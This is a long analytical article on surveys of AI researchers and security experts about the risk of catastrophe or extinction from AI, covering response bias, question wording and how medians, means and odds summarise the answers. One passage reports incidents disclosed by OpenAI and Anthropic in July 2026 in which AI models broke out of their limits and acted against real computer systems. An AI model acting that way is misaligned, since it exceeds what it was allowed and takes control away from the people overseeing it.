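He is right that few people answered the question and that campaigners chose the more alarming one. The 4% is a mistake, though, because most participants never saw that question and so can't be counted as having declined to answer it. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to critics of the surveys, explains that each participant gets a random selection of questions because the organisers want to ask more than one person has time to answer.

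The general question gives a fairer estimate of the response rate. It went to everyone and drew 559 answers from 4,271 invitations, or 13%. People who received the question about control presumably answered at a similar rate, so their 162 answers represent a random subset of roughly 1,200 invitations. Sundin's figure is therefore about a third of what it should be. The survey's overall rate of 17% is slightly too high because it includes people who left early.

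Asking fewer people makes the result less precise. If half of 162 people say 10% or more, the usual margin of error is about 8 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 4 points for 559 answers. But when a computer decides at random who gets a question, worried and unworried people are equally likely to get it, so the error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. If unworried people refuse to answer more often than worried people, however, the result comes out too high, and sending more invitations would not correct it.

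AI Impacts also replies that different wordings of the question gave similar answers. The three medians in 2022 were 5%, 5% and 10%, and in 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. AI Impacts concludes from this that the median respondent sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. That inference about respondents is sound, but it supports the 5% median better than the claim that half of them say at least 10%. That claim holds for the question about control but not for the other wordings, where the share fell as much as 12 percentage points short of half in 2023.

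The reply also relies mostly on data from 2023, when 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers both years, reports that only 73% finished in 2022. Of the 738 people who responded that year, 179 gave no usable answer to the general question. Had they all answered, the share giving at least 10% could have been anywhere from 36% (if none of them had said 10% or more) to 61% (if all of them had), instead of 48%. They may simply have run out of time. But the share was ten points lower on the same question in 2023, and the higher dropout in 2022 may be part of the reason. Adding four more publication venues probably didn't contribute to the drop, because authors from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.

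The survey shows that 48% of the machine-learning authors who answered the general question in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Sundin's headline also goes beyond the evidence, because a survey too weak to establish that half of AI researchers hold a view can't disprove it either.

### How much the non-respondents could matter

Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a survey invitation and 150 reply, a response rate of 15%, the same as AI Impacts had in 2023. Of those who reply, 60 people, or 40%, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The views of the other 850 are unknown, so the share of all 1,000 who would give that answer could be anywhere from 6% (60 people), if none of the 850 would, to 91% (910 people), if all of them would.

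Anyone who rejects every assumption about non-respondents has to accept that the true figure could be anywhere in that range, which is too wide to be useful. The range also supports a low figure no more than a high one.

A narrower answer requires guessing how much more likely worried people are to reply. If they are three times as likely, the 1,000 invitations went to about 182 worried people, a third of whom replied (60), and 818 others, 11% of whom replied (90). The true share of worried people would then be about 18%, less than half the 40% found among those who replied.

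In general, if *s* is the worried share of respondents and worried people are *k* times as likely to reply, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). The formula doesn't include the response rate, so a survey with a 60% response rate would be just as wrong if worried people were still three times as likely to reply, although a gap that large is less likely when most people answer.

| How likely the worried are to reply, compared with others | True share if 40% of respondents are worried | True share if 48% are, as in 2022 |
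|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 18% | 24% |
| Twice as likely | 25% | 32% |
| One and a half times as likely | 31% | 38% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 48% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% | 58% |
| One-third as likely | 67% | 73% |

Resolving the dispute therefore depends on the size of *k*, which nobody has measured. In the second-to-last row, "half of AI researchers" would be exactly right for a survey that found 40%. In the top row, the claim would be badly wrong, though nearly one in five researchers would still see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

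### What AI Impacts did about it

The organisers tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. The opening page of AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire describes the subject only as progress in artificial intelligence, and the 2023 invitations described it as "the future of AI progress", with no mention of risk in either. Recipients could still recognise AI Impacts, which has received money from funders concerned about AI risk, or follow the links to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She concedes that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

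The organisers also offered money to give people without strong views a reason to take part. In 2022, most participants could expect about $50 for a survey of about 15 minutes. Grace, replying to a reader of an AI Impacts post, doubted that this had raised the response rate much. The following year, the team ran a pilot in which it offered payment to one group and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent several reminders.

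To measure the remaining bias, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who didn't, using public information about their careers. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps mostly correspond to a *k* of about 1.5, so a threefold difference in response rates between worried and unworried people would be larger than any the team found. But the comparison covers careers and demographics, not opinions of AI risk, which university web pages don't list.

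Most of these characteristics had no clear connection with how people answered. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower participation would make the survey's estimate too low.

Better evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. If an excess of people alarmed about AI had raised the survey's median, removing them should lower it. In its reply, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole group. These people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of concern about extinction, which is a good reason to doubt that activists produced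 the 5% median. The comparison doesn't show whether firm sceptics stayed away, because they would have thought about the risk a good deal and so would not be in this subgroup anyway.

AI Impacts defends its response rate as ordinary, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26% and surveys with very large invitation lists had lower rates. Even if that is so, a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a large bias. The University College London survey, the source of the reassuring 3% figure, had a response rate of 4%, so anyone who dismisses the AI Impacts result for its low response rate has to dismiss that one too.

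### A researcher who declined

At least one prominent sceptic of the survey chose not to answer it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as in previous years. He objected in particular to questions in which respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to outperform people at every task. He thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion, and he would have preferred careful analysis of each risk to a survey about how much to worry.

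His case shows that the mechanism critics worry about is real. Although the invitation was vague, he found out what the survey contained and didn't take part because of his opinion of it. His case doesn't show how common this is, since he was one of more than 15,000 people who were invited and didn't respond. It also doesn't show what he would have answered, because someone who dislikes a question about extinction could still put the probability at 1% or at 10%.

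In 2023, 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything. Even if all of them were sceptics put off by the questions, counting them would lower a 40% share among the 2,778 respondents only to 34%. But people who knew the earlier surveys could have refused without opening this one, and they would not be among the 492. AI Impacts invited people who declined in 2024 to explain why, and 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two mentioned consequences they feared from such research, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down or drawing attention away from systemic problems. In its reply, AI Impacts considers it possible but unlikely that 10% of non-respondents had motives like these. If all of that 10% would have given low estimates and everyone else resembled the respondents, the 40% share would fall to 37%.

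Other researchers' decisions about whether to take part are harder to interpret. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam shared some of Dietterich's objections but took part, so his answers are in the data, though he later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that ignoring such requests tilts surveys like this towards junior people, and the lower response rate among highly cited researchers fits her suspicion. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was.

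To measure the bias better, AI Impacts suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 to take part. If the extra money brought in people who would otherwise not have answered, and they gave much lower probabilities than the rest, Dietterich would look like one of many.

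## What the question asked

### A question about dates

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question poll to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has honoured for sustained contributions to the field. It did so on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The poll gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

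That September, Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The poll had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be a threat. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He could then count 92.5% of respondents as agreeing with him, but only by assuming that a danger beyond that horizon is not a threat.

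The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's reasoning counted him among the experts who saw no threat, even though he was one of the field's best-known experts worried about AI. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change, and that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would also have been imprecise, because a fellow who thought superintelligence was likely but not inevitable would still have had to pick a date.

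Their own evidence of concern came from a survey in which Bostrom asked the 100 most cited AI researchers how human-level machine intelligence would affect humanity. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This question was at least about harm, but only 29 of the 100 replied. The 15% also covers merely bad outcomes, so it doesn't show that half of the respondents saw a 15% chance of existential catastrophe.

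Etzioni responded that November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and defended his article as a source of "unique data", but he didn't answer the objection that nobody had asked the fellows about a threat. The article later carried a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which still didn't match the poll's question. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, asked whether readers would live long enough to be enslaved by AI, then presented the poll as the experts' view of Bostrom's "predictions". Dafoe and Russell had pointed out that Bostrom's book doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive.

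Etzioni's conclusion does follow if distant dangers don't deserve attention now. Some people believe that, but Etzioni assumed it without asking the fellows whether they agreed. Beliefs about whether AI will become very capable are a poor guide to beliefs about danger. In the University College London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that these researchers were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, but only 5% of them did.

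### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The University College London team ran its survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. It collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, and invited 99,516 of them, offering no payment. About 7.6% of those invited started the questionnaire, and 4,260 people, or 4.3%, completed it and consented to the use of their answers. Of these, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The team offered the survey only in English and calls its sample a convenience sample.

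The 3% figure comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team revised to 51. An answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137%.

The largest category was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people. A separate category for worries about alignment and human control of AI had 4.0%, or about 149 people.

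Karanam, who did most of the coding, used these results to answer the headline question of whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat: "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that answer, because a person can be very concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still write "misinformation" because it is already doing harm. Someone else may think extinction is very unlikely but name it because it would be so bad.

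Responses differed widely when the same survey let respondents tick as many items as they liked from a list of possible negative effects. Tech Brew reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, almost nine times the share who named misinformation as their greatest worry in the open question. For the use of personal data without consent the figure was 65%, while the open question's privacy category had 4.0%. The reasoning in Karanam's headline would imply that AI researchers aren't concerned about misinformation, privacy or anything else, since no category in the open question reached 11%. Yet respondents said that nothing about AI worried them in only 1.4% of the answers.

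These ratios differ too much to convert 3.4% into an estimate of how many researchers take existential risk seriously. The figure is better read as a minimum, since people who name extinction as their greatest worry presumably take it seriously. The true share could be much higher, though some respondents dismissed the idea. One wrote that they were not worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", only about how people use much less capable systems.

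The 3.4% also depends on how the coders divided the categories. Adding alignment and control gives a total between 4.0%, if everyone in the smaller category was also in the larger one, and 7.4%, if nobody was in both. The team also had categories for disempowerment (1.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). AI Impacts puts permanent and severe disempowerment in the same question as extinction, so people whose answers the team coded as "disempowerment" might have been thinking of the outcome AI Impacts asked about. All five categories together could cover up to 12% of answers, more than malicious use. But many of those answers may have had nothing to do with catastrophe. The team's example for alignment and control is a worry about "making increasingly high-stakes decisions" with AI that may not be aligned with our interests, which could describe AI used in a bank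 or a hospital.

Existential risk's rank outside the top ten, which Karanam emphasises, is therefore not very informative. The four categories for bad or careless use of AI together cover nearly 25% of answers, and would have ranked first by a wide margin if the team had merged them. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories, that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", and that a larger group wrote about control or alignment. The data would support a headline that few AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry.

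### The case against asking for a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately asked an open question. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as experts with special insight into the future, and that its question about extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They define risks broadly as possible threats to things people value, including livelihoods and democratic institutions as well as lives. They also cite sociological research predicting that people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. On this view, asking for a percentage makes answers look precise and hides the uncertainty that a survey of researchers ought to reveal.

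The open answers include concerns that respondents could not have expressed in reply to a question about extinction. For example, 5.1% of respondents worried most about hype and 3.9% about the concentration of power in a few hands. Bias was named by 8% of women and 4% of men. Among people who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did.

The team is also right that a question can make people think of a subject they wouldn't have raised themselves. Nearly anyone asked for the probability of extinction will give one, even if they have never thought about it before. Answers to an open question are better evidence of what researchers would bring up themselves, and they suggest that extinction is not what most researchers think of first. Anyone who cites AI Impacts to show that researchers are preoccupied with extinction is making Karanam's mistake in reverse.

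But "what one thing most worries you" also imposes a frame, because it assumes that the respondent is worried and allows only one worry. It also can't show how much researchers disagree about any particular danger, which a question about probability does well. AI Impacts' respondents gave widely varying answers, from zero upwards. Much of what O'Donovan and colleagues dislike comes from reporting only the median, which hides that range, and their own abstract does something similar when it picks out one of 51 categories.

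The two surveys are compatible, because half of all AI researchers could put the risk of extinction at 5% or more while 3% named it as their greatest worry. A journalist who presents one result as refuting the other has confused how likely researchers think extinction is with how it ranks among their worries.

### Threshold, horizon and condition

The same people can give very different answers to two questions about the probability of disaster. The clearest recent example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

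One question had a low threshold. It asked for the probability that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage, so a costly enough cyberattack would count even if it killed nobody. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median forecast of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Participants most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

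Another question had a far higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million people at today's population, compared with 50 deaths in the other question. The panel answered for three dates and for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

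| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The probabilities rise from left to right because the horizon, the date by which the event must happen, gets later. An event that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so a later horizon cannot lower the probability. The rows differ because of the condition. If progress is rapid, the event is five times as likely to happen by 2100 and more than twelve times as likely to happen by 2030.

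A reporter could accurately quote the median expert in this one survey as giving a probability of 0.08% or of 62%. The higher figure is 775 times the lower, and none of that gap comes from disagreement among the experts. Readers who saw the two figures in different newspapers would probably think they came from opposing groups of experts.

The 2% and 10% medians each apply to one scenario, so an overall estimate of the risk by 2100 also depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose an expert accepts both medians, gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and for simplicity treats slow progress as the only alternative. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, which is 4%. If the expert gives rapid progress a 75% chance, the overall risk is 8%. Two experts can therefore agree on the risk in each scenario and still give overall estimates that differ by a factor of two.

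The institute also asked when the smaller event would happen, if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that, in that case, it would happen by 2035. Leaving out the condition turns this into a 50% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035, which is too high. Multiplying the experts' 62% probability of the event by 50% gives about 31%, which is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

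| Median expert's answer | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| 62% for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | At least half of the experts think AI will probably cause a deadly or very costly event by 2050 | Most experts expect AI to devastate humanity |
| 50% for that event by 2035, if it happens | If there is such an event, experts think it is as likely to come by 2035 as later | Experts see even odds of a major AI disaster by 2035 |
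| 2% for over 10% of people killed by 2100, if progress is slow | The median expert sees a 2% chance of a global AI catastrophe this century if AI progress is slow up to 2030 | Experts put the risk from AI at 2% |
| 10% for over 10% of people killed by 2100, if progress is rapid | The median expert sees a 10% chance of a global AI catastrophe this century if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | Experts see a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity |
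| 67% as AI's share of all such catastrophic risk by 2100, if progress is rapid | If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe to AI | Experts see a two-thirds chance of an AI catastrophe |

The threshold can change which group looks more worried. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave much higher probabilities of extinction than superforecasters. On Wave 9's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, the superforecasters' median was higher. The two studies had different participants and took place four years apart, so the threshold may not explain all of the reversal. But it makes sense that people who doubt long arguments about extinction would readily believe that an expensive cyberattack could happen.

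The threshold for a "catastrophe" depends on the source. In Wave 9, the word means the death of a tenth of humanity. The Institute for Security and Technology used it for 10 million deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, describes many AI risks as potentially catastrophic and has its own definition.

### A survey that closed in July

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners shows the effect of thresholds in a different profession, as well as the effect of timing. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks, offered them $150, and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most respondents (87%) were current or former US government employees. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing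 superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that its sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important issue.

Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only 26% of respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. A headline could accurately say that this group sees a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI, or that most of the group puts the chance of extinction below one in a hundred.

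In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that 33% of respondents "expected" AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expected it. The release also describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", while the report describes it only as AI operating outside human control. An AI system that breaks out of a test for an afternoon would fit the report's description but not the release's.

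The survey's best-known result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology got this figure by comparing each person's answers to two separate questions, one about how likely a catastrophe is and one about how much risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a usable answer to both, so the 61% is 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample. Respondents also chose ranges instead of exact figures. For 45% of the 56, the estimated risk was in a higher range than the acceptable risk. Another 16% chose the same range for both, and without them the result is not a majority. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% could be in that second group, although the risk is below their limit.

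Less than a week after the survey closed, news began to emerge of AI models that had broken out of their limits and acted against real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed one such incident on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three more on 30 July. The lead author believes these incidents would have changed the answers. That is plausible, especially as several respondents had written that their forecasts of AI progress had already changed in recent months, but nobody has asked the same people again. The incidents might have greatly raised estimates of a temporary loss of control while barely changing estimates of a permanent one.

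Wave 9 of the expert panel also closed two days before a relevant event. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't fulfil the forecast, though a reporter might think it did, because both models were already on the market and the question was about initial release. Still, the suspension was important information that the respondents didn't have.

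Over longer periods, old answers can mislead badly. In 2016, only 7.5% of the AAAI fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years, or by 2041. In the 2026 security survey, the median forecast for when human-level AI would advance to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never happen. The fellows were AI researchers and the 2026 respondents mostly were not, so these figures can't show how far opinion has moved within either group. The University College London results from summer 2024 are easy to mistake for newer ones because the team published them twice, first in *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and a year later in the paper with the 3% figure.

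Asking the same people again gives a better measure of change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes its panel's first attempt at this, in which participants again answered a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The security survey's three questions about catastrophe would also be worth repeating, since the 111 people who answered them have now seen what happened that summer.

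## How a spread of answers becomes one figure

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 machine-learning authors and asked four questions about catastrophe, which drew 5,341 answers in total. Scientific American observed that the headlines that followed were all versions of one claim, that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

The answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and the 2023 results appear to be its latest. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 question about the pace of progress, 35% chose slower, but the question was about hopes,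 not policy, so the two results can't show how far opinion has moved.

### The answers behind the 5%

Respondents to the 2023 survey received the general question about the long run, which assumes that machines will one day outdo people at every task. They also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The table combines the medians and means from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) with the shares in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

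| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

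The published figures are most detailed for the general question. About 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome a chance of less than 5%. Another 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, 28% at least 10% but less than 25%, and 10% gave it 25% or more. The 42% includes people who answered zero, who were at most 36% of all respondents, because 64% gave both the best and the worst outcome a chance above zero.

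Most of the 20% probably wrote exactly 5%, since few people making a rough guess write 6% or 7%. When answers pile up on round numbers like this, the median can jump. On the first direct question, 47% of respondents said at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the question about control, 51% did, and the median was 10%. Four more people in every hundred were enough to double it. (The answers have the same illogical order as in 2022, with loss of control likelier than disaster from AI of any kind. The 2023 groups were several times larger, so chance is a less likely explanation this time.)

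The general question and the first direct question both have a median of 5%, but the mean is 9% on the general question and 16.2% on the direct one. The direct question drew many more high answers, which the median doesn't show. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the middle half of answers to the direct question spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range must lie between zero and the median of 5%, so the top lies between 19% and 24%, and at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. On the general question, only one in ten gave 25% or more.

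This is odd because the general question gives extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome and already assumes very capable machines, so its mean should, if anything, be the higher of the two. The format may explain the gap, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may leave less for the worst one than people who are asked about it alone. Differences in who responded can't explain it, because nearly everyone who answered a direct question also answered the general one.

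### Hope and fear in the same person

A headline figure for the risk also leaves out what else the same people expect. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance.

Multiplying the first two shares shows that about 33% of all respondents expected AI to turn out well on balance but still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They make up more than half of the 58% of respondents who saw at least that chance. A reporter could write "most AI researchers expect good outcomes from AI" or "most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe", and a third of the respondents would count towards both majorities.

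### Median, mean and geometric mean of odds

Some forecasters prefer to combine probabilities with the geometric mean of odds rather than the median or the mean. Suppose three experts put a risk at 1%, 5% and 50%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so theirs are 1/99, 1/19 and 1. Multiplying the three gives about 0.00053, and the cube root of that (because there are three experts) is 0.081. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so the combined estimate is 0.081/1.081, or about 7.5%.

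| Three experts' answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| 0%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 1%, 5%, 99% | 5% | 35% | 27.3% |

The median is 5% in every row. It describes the typical respondent's view well, but it would be the same whether the most worried expert said 50% or 99%.

The mean suits someone who has to act on one probability and has no reason to trust any expert more than another. It is the chance of disaster if one of the three experts is right and each is equally likely to be. It barely changes depending on whether an expert answers 1% or 0.01%, though the second answer is a hundred times lower.

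Mean probabilities also add up to 100% across all possible outcomes, while medians may not. In the 2023 survey, the means for the five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9%. The medians were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5%, which add up to only 75%. Presenting the five medians as a typical researcher's forecast therefore leaves 25% of the probability unassigned.

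The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers. A fall from 1% to 0.01% affects it about as much as a rise from 50% to 99%, because each changes the odds by a factor of about 100. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds this appealing in theory, but only if the extreme answers should be taken at face value. Someone who answered 0.01% may have had good reasons or may just have been overconfident.

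Zeros are a bigger problem, because a single zero makes the result zero, whatever everyone else said. An analyst can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. In 2022, a quarter of the answers to AI Impacts' general question were zero. With that many zeros, replacing each with one in a million instead of one in a thousand divides the combined odds by 5.6. Adamczewski, analysing the 2023 survey's forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, couldn't use the method directly because so many of the probabilities were practically 0 or 1. He rejected replacing zeros this way for a headline result because the choice of number is so subjective.

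The mean can also mislead, because a few extreme answers can dominate it. Some respondents to the 2023 survey estimated how many years it would take until there was a 90% chance that machines could do every human job better and more cheaply. The median answer was 100 years, and the mean was about a million. Some people had written "never", which the survey team recorded as 100 million years, and one such answer in every hundred is enough to produce a mean of a million. Analysts therefore usually average the probabilities for a given year instead of the years themselves.

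Two questions about nearly the same thing produced very different dates. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *job* until 2116. Adamczewski found that the earlier date had been reported far more widely. He argues that publishing both without an overall result left room for selective reading, and he merges them into one forecast with a median of 2073. That is a fair argument for combining answers further, since a writer with several figures can pick the one that suits the story.

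But he would not publish 2073 alone. His suggested wording gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, then adds that the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048. He has "very high" confidence that showing this range is an improvement, but "very low" confidence that using the median instead of the mean is one. Those confidence levels seem right, because no formula for the central estimate is clearly best, and the range is informative whichever one an analyst picks.

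### A split with no middle

Adamczewski also found that the experts' probabilities for the automation of every job by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, a pattern that none of the three methods can represent.

The 350 foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 survey were similarly split over who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035: 46% expected only a few actors, 54% expected dozens, and few chose anything in between. Suppose 100 experts answered on a scale from 0 (a single actor) to 100 (everyone), with 46 at 10 and 54 at 90. The mean would be about 53, which none of them chose. The median would be 90, but it would drop to 10 if five experts moved from 90 to 10. A headline that "most experts expect advanced AI to spread" would be accurate for the survey, but it would be reversed if about 15 of the 350 respondents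 changed their minds.

Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest a reason for the split. One camp expects larger models, more data and more computing power to keep producing better AI, so that only a few can afford to build it. The other expects breakthroughs to make advanced AI small and cheap. If this explanation is right, a middle figure is wrong under both theories, and readers learn more from the share of experts in each camp and their reasons.

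A single figure is much less misleading for two other questions in the same survey, because neither had a large opposing camp. More than 80% of the experts expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

The answers to AI Impacts' questions about extinction have a different shape again, crowded at the low end and thinning out towards the high end. The median falls among answers that many people gave, so it describes a typical respondent well enough, but it leaves out the minority who gave much higher figures.

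### What the organisers chose to highlight

The bare 5% did not come from the survey team's own summaries. The abstract of the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives neither the median nor the mean for extinction. It reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance, and it includes the figures on optimists and pessimists. When AI Impacts announced the results on its blog in January 2024, it wrote that median respondents put "5% or more" on extinction or something similar, that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more, and that there were "few confident optimists or pessimists".

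These are good choices. Readers can see from the range of shares that the wording matters, and the announcement says plainly that individuals disagreed a lot about dates. Neither text uses the mean of 16.2%, though quoting it would have been the easiest way to alarm people.

Still, every share these summaries give for the risk is of respondents who put it at or above some threshold. In the same answers, between 49% and 62% of respondents put the risk below 10%, and on the general question 42% put it below 5%. Neither summary includes these figures. Readers can work out the 49% and 62% by subtraction, but few readers of an abstract do that, and one more clause would have been enough to include them.

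### Does the exact number matter?

Katja Grace, who led the survey, doesn't think the percentage is the main result. In a comment quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, she says most AI researchers don't find it far-fetched that advanced AI could destroy humanity. She calls this general belief in a risk that isn't minuscule "much more telling than the exact percentage risk".

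Her argument avoids most of the problems with averages because it depends on how many people are above a low threshold, not how far above it they are. It also holds for all four wordings, each of which has a median of at least 5%. AI Impacts found that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the later questions had been the least worried respondents.

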